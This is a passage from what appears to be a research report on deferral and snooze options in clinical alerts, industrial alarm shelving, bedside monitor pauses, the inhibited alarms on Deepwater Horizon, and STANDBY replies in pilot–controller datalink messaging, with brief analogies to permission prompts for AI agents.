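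The Iowa snooze lasted for hours, but some alerts return within minutes. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied two alerts in cancer clinics for a year. The first reminded staff in seven clinics to ask patients about smoking. The second, in five of those clinics, prompted clinicians to discuss help with quitting. Staff could postpone either alert, but it came back after 10 minutes or as soon as someone reopened the chart.

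Postponing did not save time. For the smoking questions, staff spent an average of 52 seconds per visit postponing the alert and 53 seconds completing it. For the discussion about quitting, they spent 67 seconds postponing and 50 completing. The postponing times include every postponement in a visit. Repeated postponements can use up any time a single one saves, as in Bhatia and Mullett's film-choice example.

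The first alert fired 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and the second 2.1 times. These ratios overstate how many times an alert appeared before staff completed it, because they include alerts from visits where nobody completed the task. The variation between clinics is more informative. For the smoking questions, the ratio ranged from 1.0 in one clinic to 12.7 in another, even though both used the same software and the same ten-minute snooze. Local habits seem to matter a great deal, as with Iowa's heavy snoozers.

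Staff could also dismiss the alert quickly by pressing a button to say that they had recorded the patient's answers elsewhere in the chart. They did this in 55% of visits where the alert fired, but the answers were there in only 32%. Chen and colleagues found that a major reason was that some clinics left the paperwork to other employees, so staff skipped the questions but marked them as done. A hospital that removes or shortens a snooze should check for this, because some people may press "done" instead of "later".

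Chen and colleagues recommend a longer gap before the alert returns, or a limit of two or three alerts per visit. Iowa's results aren't strong evidence against this, because going from one hour to three still left most of a hospital stay in which the alert could return, whereas going from ten minutes to an hour could delay it until after a clinic visit had ended. But if the patient had gone home by then, the longer gap would mean dropping the question for that day.

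### The blood pressure alert

The second large source of evidence is an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how primary care clinicians in 15 clinics responded to it over a year. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose laboratory results showed kidney disease and whose blood pressure was high both at that visit and previously. It recommended a drug or a higher dose, along with a blood test, and the boxes for both were ticked by default.

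The alert was a hard stop. The clinician could accept the recommendation, override it and choose a reason from a list, or choose "remind me next visit". An override needed a justification, but a deferral didn't. The alert fired 1,243 times, with these results:

| Answer | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15% |
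| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Override: other | 81 | 7% |
| Deferral: remind me next visit | 182 | 15% |

The software recorded 59.6% of alerts as overridden and 14.6% as deferred. But in 650 of the overrides, or 88%, clinicians said they would review the chart, repeat the measurement or talk to the patient. They hadn't rejected the recommendation, since these steps could still lead to a prescription. Samal and colleagues interpret all three reasons as clinically appropriate grounds for delaying the decision. If these overrides count as postponements, clinicians put off 832 of the 1,243 alerts, or 67%, rather than 15%.

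The 67% may be too high, because the alert fired when the clinician opened the chart, often before they had talked to the patient. Some of these postponements probably lasted only a few minutes. The figure may also be too low, because clinicians who chose "other" sometimes typed comments such as "defer" or "on hold due to renal function". The number of times people press the "later" button is therefore a poor guide to how often they postpone a decision.

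These overrides had no set return condition. A clinician who chose "remind me next visit" asked the software to bring the question back, but one who chose "will review chart" had to remember to do it. That is probably fine for a five-minute task during the same visit, but anything longer carries the same risk as a suspended task in the OASIS specification.

Even choosing "accept" could postpone the decision, because it only put the recommended orders in a shopping cart, where the clinician could sign them, cancel them or leave them pending. Clinicians put an order for the blood test in the cart in 28% of alerts but signed only a third of those orders. For two common types of blood pressure drug, they signed 33% to 39% of orders to start the drug but only 12% to 14% of orders to change the dose. They never signed an order for an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.

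The categories also overlap. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* explains that a clinician could both place an order and give a reason for overriding or deferring, and that the researchers couldn't tell how often this happened. Blood test orders, overrides and deferrals add up to slightly more than 100% of alerts, so at least 2% of alerts must have had both an order and a reason, and the true share could be much larger.

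### Does having to give a reason change the answer?

Clinicians had to justify overriding an alert but not deferring it, so some may have deferred to avoid giving a reason. Samal and colleagues raise this possibility, but also suggest that the clinicians may have found the advice useful and been too busy to act on it. Overrides were four times as common as deferrals, which would be surprising if avoiding the justification were the main motive. But giving a justification took very little effort, since clinicians could pick a reason from a list. A requirement to type an explanation might have led many more of them to choose "remind me next visit".

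The best way to find out would be to require a reason for deferral in some randomly chosen clinics and not in others, which none of these studies did.

Of the 182 deferrals, only 18 (10%) were followed by another at the next visit, and sometimes at several visits after that. Comparing this low rate with the constant snoozing at Iowa is unfair to Iowa, because some of the 182 patients may not have come back before the study ended, and others may have had normal blood pressure at their next visit, leaving nothing to defer. Without knowing how many alerts returned, we can't say how often clinicians deferred them again.

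The hard stop may have caused some errors. Samal and colleagues reviewed eight prescriptions that clinicians had later cancelled as errors, and patients had pointed out four of the mistakes. One patient found a blood pressure drug on their medication list that they had never taken, and the doctor replied that the order was probably a misunderstanding. Four cases are few, but they suggest that people who have to answer before they can continue will sometimes accept something by accident, especially when the software has already ticked the boxes.

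### Did patients do better?

A randomized trial of the alert, which included 2,026 patients, provides some evidence about their health. In *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024) paired similar clinicians and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the alert. For the others, the software silently recorded when the alert would have fired.

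After 180 days, systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had fallen by an average of 14.6 mm Hg in the alert group and 11.7 mm Hg in the comparison group. The 2.9 mm Hg difference was statistically significant and very close to the 3 mm Hg that the researchers had considered worthwhile across a whole population of patients. Blood pressure was under control in 50.4% of the alert group and 47.1% of the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

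Clinicians who received the alert were also more likely to place and sign an order that matched its advice (49.9% compared with 34.6%). They signed few orders inside the alert, so they must have placed many of these elsewhere in the software. Some who answered "will discuss with patient" presumably did so and then prescribed the drug in the usual way. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that clinicians ignored the advice.

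The large fall in the comparison group also suggests that waiting for another measurement was often sensible. The trial selected patients because their blood pressure was high on the day, and some of those readings would have come down without any change in treatment, so a second reading could change the decision.

The trial compared clinicians who received the whole alert with clinicians who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the deferral option itself helped. Those who received the alert also got an email asking them to pledge to follow the guidelines or explain why not. The benefit could have come from the reminder, the ticked boxes or the pledge, and it might have been just as large without the "remind me next visit" option.

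### Postponements in other alerts

Other studies rarely report deferral in a way that allows a comparison. *Improving Pneumococcal Vaccination Rates in High Risk Rheumatology Patients* (Sheth, Vera and colleagues, 2019) describes an alert that let staff order a vaccine or record why the patient had refused or deferred it. Vaccination rose from 27.9% to 61.5% of eligible patients in the first phase. In the second phase, which covered more patients and another vaccine, it rose from 49.6% to 77%. But the paper reports deferrals together with refusals, orders and completed vaccinations, so it isn't clear how many patients deferred or how many later came back. The project also trained staff and gave them regular feedback, which could explain much of the improvement.

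An alert in *Using Electronic Clinical Decision Support to Examine Vision Rehabilitation Referrals* (2022) required 15 ophthalmologists to either order a referral or decline to order one, with no separate option to defer. It appeared when a patient had poor eyesight or had lost part of their field of vision. A doctor who wanted to raise the subject at the next visit would presumably have had to choose "don't order", and so would have been counted with those who thought the referral was pointless.

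In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason for overriding was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports similar promises in overrides of allergy alerts. The doctor prescribes the drug now and promises to watch for problems later, so the decision is not deferred. The promise also doesn't guarantee that the override is appropriate. The study of 496 overrides judged about a third of them inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at increased risk or made the treatment less effective.

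Time pressure probably contributes to all of this. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, clinicians said they were often behind schedule, and those who were behind were much less likely to accept an alert's suggestion. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, by contrast, people with timers followed flawed AI advice more often, probably because agreeing with the machine finished the task. In a clinic, accepting a suggestion usually means more work, such as explaining a new drug to the patient, so a hurried clinician has a reason to say no or "later".

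### Agreeing on what to call it

Two reports for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality are attempts to standardize the reasons that clinicians and patients give for not following an alert. For the first, *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 reasons from health systems and software companies, then sorted them into six broad groups.

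The taxonomy puts postponements in several categories. "Defer", "Snooze" and "Show me next time" count as having too little time. "I need to review the chart" and "I have not yet seen the patient" count as alerts that came at the wrong point in the clinician's work. "Defer 6 months due to acute comorbidity", used when a patient is currently too ill with something else, counts as advice that doesn't apply to the patient. The taxonomy also treats every deferral as an override, whereas the kidney study counted the two separately. A hospital that adopted the taxonomy would therefore report a higher override rate than the kidney study did for the same clicks.

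The follow-up report is more useful for designing buttons. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, suggest short phrases that software could show to users, with blanks for developers to fill in. Three of them are types of deferral:

- "Will address in (future/next) visit", for lack of time
- "Remind me in ____", for an alert that came at a bad moment
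- "Awaiting ____", for missing information, such as a test result or a specialist's opinion

Iowa's alert lacked another suggested answer, "Not my role". If clinicians outside the main team had been able to choose it, the hospital could have distinguished those who meant to return to the alert from those who should never have received it. It could then have stopped sending the alert to the second group, much as NYU Langone did.

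These phrases record why someone is waiting, but they don't by themselves bring the alert back. "Remind me in two days" at least gives the software a time to show it again. "Awaiting lab results" would bring the alert back only if the developer connected it to the laboratory system, so that it fired when the result arrived. Boxwala and colleagues recommend giving the categories standard codes and then testing them in several health systems. Such a test could also record how many postponed alerts came back and what the clinician decided the second time. None of the hospital alert studies covered here reported this in full.

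## Shelved and silenced alarms in control rooms and intensive care

Control rooms have a more carefully designed way to defer alarms than hospitals do. An operator who shelves an alarm usually gives a reason and a time limit, and the alarm moves to a separate list that colleagues can check. Two standards require control systems to offer this, but there is very little evidence on how well it works, because most writing about shelving comes from companies that sell alarm software or advice. The audio pause button on hospital bedside monitors stops the noise for a short time, often two minutes, and leaves the warning on the screen. Researchers have measured how quickly nurses respond to bedside alarms, but those studies don't show whether the pause helps or harms patients.

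### What operators can do with an alarm

In a refinery or power station, sensors measure things like pressure and temperature, and the control system raises an alarm when a measurement passes a set limit. The international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022) defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, similarly recommends giving operators enough time to respond before the plant's condition gets worse.

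Unlike a permission prompt, an alarm does not pause the process it concerns. A folder that an AI agent has asked to delete stays untouched while the reviewer decides, but an overfilling tank keeps filling while the alarm is pending, and the operator has no "deny" button to stop it.

The operator or the software can stop an alarm from demanding attention in four ways:

| Action | Who does it | What happens to the alarm | What ends it |
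|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | Operator | The sound stops, but the alarm stays on the main list | The process returns to normal |
| Shelving | Operator | It leaves the main list and makes no sound | A time limit, or the operator |
| Designed suppression | Software, using rules that engineers wrote in advance | It stays off the main list under certain conditions | Those conditions no longer hold |
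| Taking out of service | Staff, for example during maintenance | It stays off while the equipment is down | The equipment goes back into use |

According to Slaugenhaupt's *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number?*, the last three are the forms of suppression in the American standard, ISA-18.2. Only shelving is a deferral option in the sense used here, since an operator chooses it for a particular alarm and expects the alarm to come back.

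Acknowledging an alarm is easy to mistake for deferring it, partly because plants use acknowledgment differently. In the IEC standard, acknowledging an alarm only confirms that the operator has recognized it. But the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) describes an alternative practice in which operators accept an alarm only after dealing with it. An acknowledged alarm may therefore be still pending or already dealt with, depending on the plant, so an operator who changed plants could badly misread the alarm list. The Directorate recommends that each site write down which practice it follows.

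### Shelving step by step

Suppose a faulty sensor on a drain tank sets off a false alarm every two minutes, and nobody can replace it until morning. According to the Norwegian guidance, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, while one every two minutes is likely to be too demanding. This sensor alone is therefore likely to overload an operator, even if the rest of the plant is quiet.

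In the software described in AVEVA's *Shelve alarms*, operators can by default shelve alarms of low and medium severity, but not high or critical ones. A plant can also limit who can shelve alarms and how many each person can shelve. No one can shelve all the alarms in an area at once.

The operator then enters a reason, such as "faulty sensor, replacement due tomorrow", and chooses a duration. The alarm moves from the main list to the shelved list, and the system records who shelved it, from which workstation, why, when, and until when. In the Norwegian design, the alarm also remains on the plant diagrams, marked as shelved and less prominent than the others. A colleague looking at the tank on a diagram can still see that the alarm is active.

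When the time runs out, the alarm returns to the main list automatically. The operator can also bring it back early, which matters because the event the operator is waiting for may happen before then. If a technician replaces the sensor at 9 a.m. and the alarm is shelved until 4 p.m., the tank has a working sensor but no effective alarm for seven hours, unless somebody remembers to unshelve it.

An eight-hour shelving prevents 240 false alarms in this example. Suppose the tank also actually overfills about once every 1,000 hours. The chance of an overfill while the alarm is shelved is then a little under 1% for eight hours and about 15% for a week. A short limit makes sense if the sensor will soon be working again, but if the operator shelves the alarm again every eight hours, the risk over the week is the same 15%.

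The last step is the handover at the end of a shift. If the operator shelves the alarm for eight hours and goes home after two, it comes back six hours into a colleague's shift. Unlike a snoozed alert at the Iowa hospital, a shelved alarm generally disappears from the main list for everyone using that console, so the next operator effectively defers a decision without knowing it. The obvious remedy is to read the shelved list at handover.

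An article on Instrumentation.co.za that promotes one supplier's software recommends checking the shelved list every day, and tracking how long alarms stay shelved and how often operators shelve the same one. It also cites EEMUA, a British engineering association, which recommends keeping fewer than 30 alarms shelved. Reviewing 29 alarms carefully at a handover would still take nearly ten minutes, at 20 seconds each.

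### What the standards require

The current American standard is *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted its standard, IEC 62682, from the 2009 edition of the American one. The current edition of IEC 62682, from 2022, includes some of the changes ISA made in 2016. ISA planned to start on a new version in 2023, but in 2026 it was still referring readers to the 2016 edition.

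Both standards require control systems to have a shelving function, according to *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, a page from the engineering consultancy exida. This fits the aim of the 2016 revision, which ISA describes as strengthening the requirements for control system capabilities. The IEC standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and its section on shelving contains both, along with rules for displaying shelved alarms. It also lists shelving among the topics for a site's "alarm philosophy", the document that sets out how the site handles alarms, and covers unauthorized suppression in its section on monitoring.

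These standards matter even where no law mentions them. Slaugenhaupt notes that American safety regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark, so after an accident, a company that ignored it might have to explain why.

But exida reports that many companies hesitate to let operators use their software's shelving function, presumably because they worry that somebody will shelve an important alarm and forget about it. Without shelving, the operator with the faulty sensor has to acknowledge the same false alarm 30 times an hour, and may well start acknowledging alarms without reading them.

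The Norwegian guidance, which a research institute wrote for the country's offshore oil regulator, calls shelving a "last resort". It recommends first trying to prevent the false alarms. For example, if a reading flickers around its limit, engineers can add a dead band, so that the alarm clears only when the reading has moved some way back toward normal. They can also write rules that hide an alarm when it is irrelevant, such as a low-pressure alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. Operators should need to shelve only the nuisance alarms that these measures don't prevent.

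If so, frequent shelving is a sign that engineers need to fix something, and the Directorate suggests searching the logs for alarms that operators often shelve. This seems a better use of the logs than looking for operators who shelve too much, although the Iowa data suggest that both are worth checking for.

The guidance recommends requiring a reason for shelving but treats a time limit as optional. The kidney disease alert required no reason for a deferral. Requiring a reason probably discourages people from deferring just to clear the screen, but it also slows shelving, which becomes a serious problem when many alarms arrive at once.

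### Alarm floods

An alarm flood happens when so many alarms go off together that operators can't tell which ones matter. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a compressor that supplies air to equipment around a plant. If its motor fails, the only useful alarm is the first one, about the motor, but the operator also gets a dozen or more from the devices that have lost their air, and then more from the systems that depend on those devices.

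The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. The official investigation found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. Under the Norwegian guidance, anything above 10 a minute during a major upset is "definitely excessive" and very likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a 1998 report for the British regulator concluded that similar problems were widespread in industry.

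Shelving would have been almost no help at Milford Haven. If selecting an alarm, giving a reason and setting a time took ten seconds, an operator who did nothing else for 11 minutes could have shelved 66 alarms, but would have had no time to find out what was wrong with the refinery. Shelving suits a single alarm that keeps repeating, but in an alarm flood the software has to sort the alarms, using rules that engineers wrote beforehand.

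The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports the most detailed experiment on this. Six pairs of professional operators each dealt with 16 simulated faults in a realistic nuclear control room in Norway. In some trials they saw every alarm. In others, software removed nuisance alarms, cutting the total by about half, or removed both nuisance and redundant alarms, cutting it by about three-quarters.

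Removing alarms had surprisingly little effect on how well the operators did. All the crews detected the faults and handled them effectively, and the differences between the alarm systems were modest. The researchers concluded that the test had not been too easy. They thought the crews had made up for the extra alarms by using other sources of information, such as diagrams and trend graphs. One operator stopped using the alarm system as soon as he understood what had gone wrong. However, with only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers had deliberately tested only well-designed alarm systems.

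Ten of the 12 operators ranked the largest reduction in alarms first, and all 12 ranked seeing every alarm last. But they didn't want the software to delete alarms. After a reactor shuts down, for example, operators expect certain alarms and use them to check that everything happened as it should. Ten of the 12 preferred to have the less important alarms on a list they could open when they wanted, rather than on a separate screen that was always visible.

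That list resembles a shelved list, but the software filled it, so the experiment is little evidence of how well operators choose what to shelve. However, the operators said they didn't want to be able to change the suppression level during a fault, because a colleague might think a different level was in use and misunderstand the situation. A shelved alarm carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since a colleague who doesn't know about it may take a quiet screen to mean that all is well.

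Suppression also has limits in a real alarm flood. Cutting alarms by three-quarters at Milford Haven would have left about six a minute, still in the range described in the Norwegian guidance as hard to cope with.

### Does shelving work?

Few published studies compare a plant's alarms before and after it introduced shelving, and figures on how many alarms operators shelve, or for how long, are hard to find. The closest thing to a site study is *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management* (Snelgar, 2015), an engineering student's dissertation about a large coal-fired power station. Snelgar measured the station's alarms over six months, investigated the causes of the worst ones and identified improvements that could reduce the alarm rate by 40%.

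This figure is a projection, and it assumes that faulty alarms are fixed rather than shelved. It still supports the Norwegian view that a plant should start with repairs. If a small number of bad alarms cause 40% of the load, an operator could get most of the same relief by shelving them, but would have to do so again each time the time limit ran out, and the sensors would still be faulty.

The lack of studies is odd, because the data should already exist. Shelving software records the person, the reason and the times for each alarm, which is more than the Iowa researchers had for each snooze. A company could use these records to find out how often shelving hid a real problem. It could also set an eight-hour limit on shelving in some units and a one-week limit in others, then compare how often operators renewed it. Until somebody publishes such a study, the case for shelving rests mainly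 on the reasonable argument that removing an alarm temporarily, with a record, is better than letting operators learn to ignore it.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 crew members. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) listed bypassed alarms and automatic shutdown systems, poor maintenance, and inadequate training among the failures that kept the crew from controlling the disaster.

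The Deepwater Horizon rig had gas detectors that could set off a crew-wide alarm. The rig's chief electronics technician said it was standard practice to set certain detectors to "inhibited", according to a passage of the Coast Guard report quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. Gas would still show up on the control panel, but no alarm would sound, so that false alarms would not wake the crew.

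The technician, Mike Williams, told investigators in 2010 that the alarm had been inhibited for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). He also testified that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed that the alarms weren't working and provided statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

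These accounts can be partly reconciled, because if only some detectors were inhibited, others could still have set off alarms. gCaptain, a news site for mariners, also argues that "inhibited" is misleading, because the detectors worked normally and the officers on the bridge could still see their readings. The setting removed the automatic warning to everyone else, so a person on the bridge had to notice the panel, understand it and sound the general alarm by hand. That is a lot to expect of someone in an emergency, and the Coast Guard found that the crew did not follow its own emergency procedures.

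A time limit would probably have made little difference, because nobody seems to have inhibited the detectors for a good reason, such as welding nearby, and then forgotten to turn them back on. Williams said that he had reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him that their orders were to keep it that way. With a 12-hour limit, the crew would have had to renew the setting about 730 times over the year. The Coast Guard summed up the company's safety culture as "running it until it breaks", and such a company would probably have made the renewals routine or found a way around the limit.

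A time limit might still have helped a little. Renewing the setting twice a day would have left a long record that an inspector could have questioned, and on any given night someone might have failed to renew it, which would have left the alarm working. But relying on someone to neglect their duties would be a strange way to protect a crew.

Limits on who could silence alarms, and which ones, would probably have mattered more. The Norwegian guidance, which didn't apply in American waters, counts fire and gas alarms among the "key alarms" that operators should not be able to shelve easily. Engineers could also have dealt with the false alarms by letting a single detector stay silent but sounding the general alarm whenever two or more detected gas at once. The return condition would then have been new evidence of danger rather than a set time. Steam from one shower would not have woken the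 crew, but a large cloud of gas would have.

### The audio pause on bedside monitors

A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks readings such as a patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one goes outside its limits. A nurse can press a button to pause the sound for a fixed time, often two minutes. The warning and the patient's readings stay on the screen, and the sound starts again if the problem is still there when the pause ends. Many monitors also let staff turn an alarm off indefinitely, which is riskier.

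*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. Most made no sound, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two such patients would hear one about every four minutes, which exceeds the manageable rate of one every five minutes given in the Norwegian guidance. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms checked in the study, 89% were false.

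Two studies by Bonafide and colleagues used video to measure how quickly nurses in a children's hospital responded to monitor alarms. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015) found that nurses took longer to respond if they had heard more alarms that required no action in the previous two hours, which looks like alarm fatigue. *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), a larger study of 100 children, did not find the same link.

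In the 2017 study, only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. The typical response time was about ten minutes, but just over one minute for alarms about potentially fatal heart rhythms. The nurses therefore seem to have been fairly good at telling which alarms were urgent, and a slow response to the others may have been sensible. Each extra hour of a shift added about 15% to the response time. This supports the idea that a deferred item may get less attention when it comes back, although tiredness, workload and the time of day could all contribute to the slowdown.

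Neither study compared different lengths of audio pause, or monitors with and without one. Most of the delay also came before any nurse had reached the patient, so it is evidence about unanswered alarms rather than paused ones.

The evidence on missed events is mostly about alarms that staff had turned off. In *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, described 98 alarm-related incidents reported over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. Inappropriately turned-off alarm signals contributed to 36 of the 98. Hospitals report these incidents voluntarily, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is, but they suggest why a pause that ends by itself is safer than an off switch.

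If the pause is very short, some nurses will probably turn the alarm off instead, which leaves it with no return condition. When a harmless problem lasts half an hour, a nurse with a two-minute pause has to press the button 15 times. The ten-minute alert in the cancer clinics had a similar problem.

Compared with the audio pause, shelving hides more of the alarm and has more safeguards:

| | Shelving an industrial alarm | Pausing a bedside alarm |
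|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Operators, often with limits by role and severity | Usually any member of staff at the monitor |
| How long it lasts | A time that the operator chooses, often hours | A fixed time, often two minutes |
| What stays visible | An entry on the shelved list, and often a mark on the plant diagram | The warning and the patient's readings |
| Reason required | Usually | No |
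| What brings it back | The time limit, or an operator | The end of the pause, if the problem continues |

Much of this difference makes sense. A nurse who pauses an alarm is normally next to the patient and can see whether anything is wrong, so a written reason would add little. A control-room operator may be a kilometre from the tank and has to rely on the screen alone. Shelving also has to last until a technician can make a repair, whereas a nurse can often fix a loose sensor in under two minutes.

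Designers have also proposed a feature similar to an audio pause for control rooms. A "silent control room" button would mute or quieten all alarms for a limited time during a severe upset, so that operators could think. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends against it because it would let a plant keep an alarm system that becomes useless when operators need it most. If a plant installs one anyway, the Directorate wants strict rules against misuse and a design in which safety-critical alarms always sound.

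## The STANDBY reply between pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots and air traffic controllers who exchange text messages can accept or refuse an instruction or request, or answer STANDBY, which means that a proper answer will follow shortly. Usually one person sends the message and another answers it, so this isn't strictly a case of reviewing automated proposals. It is useful here because the rules for waiting are unusually exact. They cover what STANDBY does to a message, what has to follow it and, in Europe, how many seconds each side has to reply. There is much less evidence on how well the rules work.

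### Open and closed messages

Controller-pilot data link communications, or CPDLC, lets controllers and pilots send text messages chosen from a list of standard phrases instead of speaking over the radio. A controller can use it to send a clearance, which is permission or an instruction to do something such as climb. Urgent matters normally stay on the radio. In its rules for domestic flights, *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells controllers not to text clearances that need immediate action unless they can't use voice.

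The international guidance is ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2016), from the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It calls a message open until the sender's system receives the reply that the message requires. An open message is therefore pending in the sense used here. Four replies matter most:

| Reply | Who can send it | Meaning | Closes the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
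| WILCO | Pilot | Will comply | Yes |
| UNABLE | Either | Cannot comply | Yes |
| STANDBY | Either | An answer will follow shortly | No |
| REQUEST DEFERRED | Controller | Expect a long delay | No |

The FAA's *Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)*, which contains the American rules for ocean flights, defines STANDBY and REQUEST DEFERRED the same way except for the length of the delay they indicate. Neither definition gives that length in minutes.

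The FAA's list for ocean flights includes REQUEST DEFERRED, but its list for domestic flights and the European system do not. This is presumably because an aircraft over the ocean may have to wait a long time for another to move out of its way, while controllers over land can usually settle a request sooner.

### One climb request, answered each way

Suppose an airliner is cruising over the ocean at 33,000 feet, and its crew asks to climb to 37,000.

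If the higher altitude is free, the controller sends a clearance to climb. This closes the crew's request but opens a new message, which the crew has to answer. If the crew replies WILCO, the aircraft climbs. If it replies UNABLE, the aircraft stays at 33,000 feet and the exchange is over. If it replies STANDBY, the aircraft also stays at 33,000 feet, but the clearance remains open and the crew must still reply WILCO or UNABLE.

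If traffic is in the way, the controller answers UNABLE, preferably with the reason. The controller can then offer 35,000 feet, but ICAO recommends doing so in a separate message so that the crew doesn't receive a refusal and a clearance together.

If a crew asks to climb and the controller needs time, perhaps to agree the climb with a colleague in the next sector, the controller should reply STANDBY. The crew then knows that somebody is assessing the request. The controller should follow up within a reasonable time, and the crew may ask what is happening if no answer comes.

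REQUEST DEFERRED signals a longer wait than STANDBY. In the manual's example, a crew that has received STANDBY gets impatient and repeats its request to climb, and the controller answers the second request with REQUEST DEFERRED. Both requests now need a final answer. The two sides have exchanged eight messages by the time the aircraft has its clearance, compared with three (request, clearance, WILCO) if the controller had approved the climb at once. Deferring a request can therefore add to the workload even when the controller ends up approving it.

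ICAO recommends that a crew waiting for a higher altitude ask when it can expect one instead of repeating the request. A controller who knows might tell the crew to expect it at 22:00. This reply is more useful than STANDBY because it gives the crew a time to plan around, but it is riskier because pilots sometimes mistake an "expect" message for a clearance. The manual limits when controllers may send these messages, and the European system leaves them out. A deferral is probably easier to mistake for approval when it reveals more about the likely answer.

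The controller could also approve the climb now but have it start later, for example after the aircraft passes a certain point. This closes the request without a second round of messages. But crews can miss the condition and climb too early, and ICAO associates these conditional clearances with "a large number of operational errors". It recommends using them only when the gain in efficiency outweighs the risk, and starting the message with an instruction to maintain the current altitude.

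### What the controller does while a clearance is open

A crew that has answered STANDBY to a climb clearance could still accept it at any moment. ICAO and the FAA therefore tell controllers to keep protecting the airspace covered by an unanswered clearance until the crew gives a proper answer. In the example, the controller has to keep other traffic away from 33,000 feet, where the airliner still is, and from the altitudes up to 37,000 feet, because it may be about to climb.

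The controller prepares for both answers, whereas the social platform that Lykouris and Weng modelled had to leave a waiting post either up or down. Preparing for both makes waiting much safer, but it takes up airspace that other flights could have used, which is a bigger problem when traffic is heavy.

The clearance may also go out of date. The controller might need the airliner to stay at 33,000 feet after all, but cannot recall a text message after sending it. The FAA requires controllers to override an open clearance by voice. They may cancel the old message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new instruction, also by voice. Otherwise, a pilot could finish reading the old clearance, press WILCO and climb into another aircraft's path. An AI agent's request carries a similar risk if someone approves it long after the circumstances have changed.

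In Europe, a controller should have only one open text exchange of each type with the same aircraft. A crew that answers STANDBY to a climb clearance therefore holds up any other text instruction about its altitude. Here too, a controller who can't wait can switch to the radio.

Open messages also cause trouble when an aircraft passes from one control centre to the next. ICAO advises the first centre to resolve them before it ends the connection. If it doesn't, the crew sees the message's status change to "aborted" and has to ask again. This is still better than a shelved alarm that outlasts a shift, because the crew learns that its request has lapsed.

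### The timers

The European system, known as ATN B1, sets a time limit for each reply. The recipient and the sender each have a timer:

| Who has to answer | Recipient's timer | Sender's timer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 seconds | 120 seconds | The crew loses the reply buttons, the controller gets an error message, and they settle it by voice |
| Controller | 250 seconds | 270 seconds, on some aircraft | The crew gets a message to repeat the request, and the controller settles it by voice |

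The recipient's timer normally runs out 20 seconds before the sender's, presumably to leave time for a last-second reply to arrive. If the sender's timer ran out first, a pilot could accept a clearance that the controller believed had expired.

When the timeout expires, the text exchange closes and the pilot and controller talk instead, while the aircraft keeps to its existing clearance. The timeout therefore counts as neither approval nor denial. This works because they have a second way to reach each other, which a reviewer answering a software prompt often lacks.

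STANDBY restarts both timers. A pilot who sends it 20 seconds after a clearance arrives has another 100 seconds, or 120 in total, whereas one who sends it after 95 seconds has 195 in total. The rule therefore gives crews more time the later they send STANDBY, even though an early STANDBY is more helpful to the controller.

STANDBY keeps a request open for only a limited time, which makes long deferrals awkward. A controller who needed 20 minutes to answer would have to send STANDBY at least four times to keep the request open. Answering UNABLE and letting the crew ask again later would usually be simpler.

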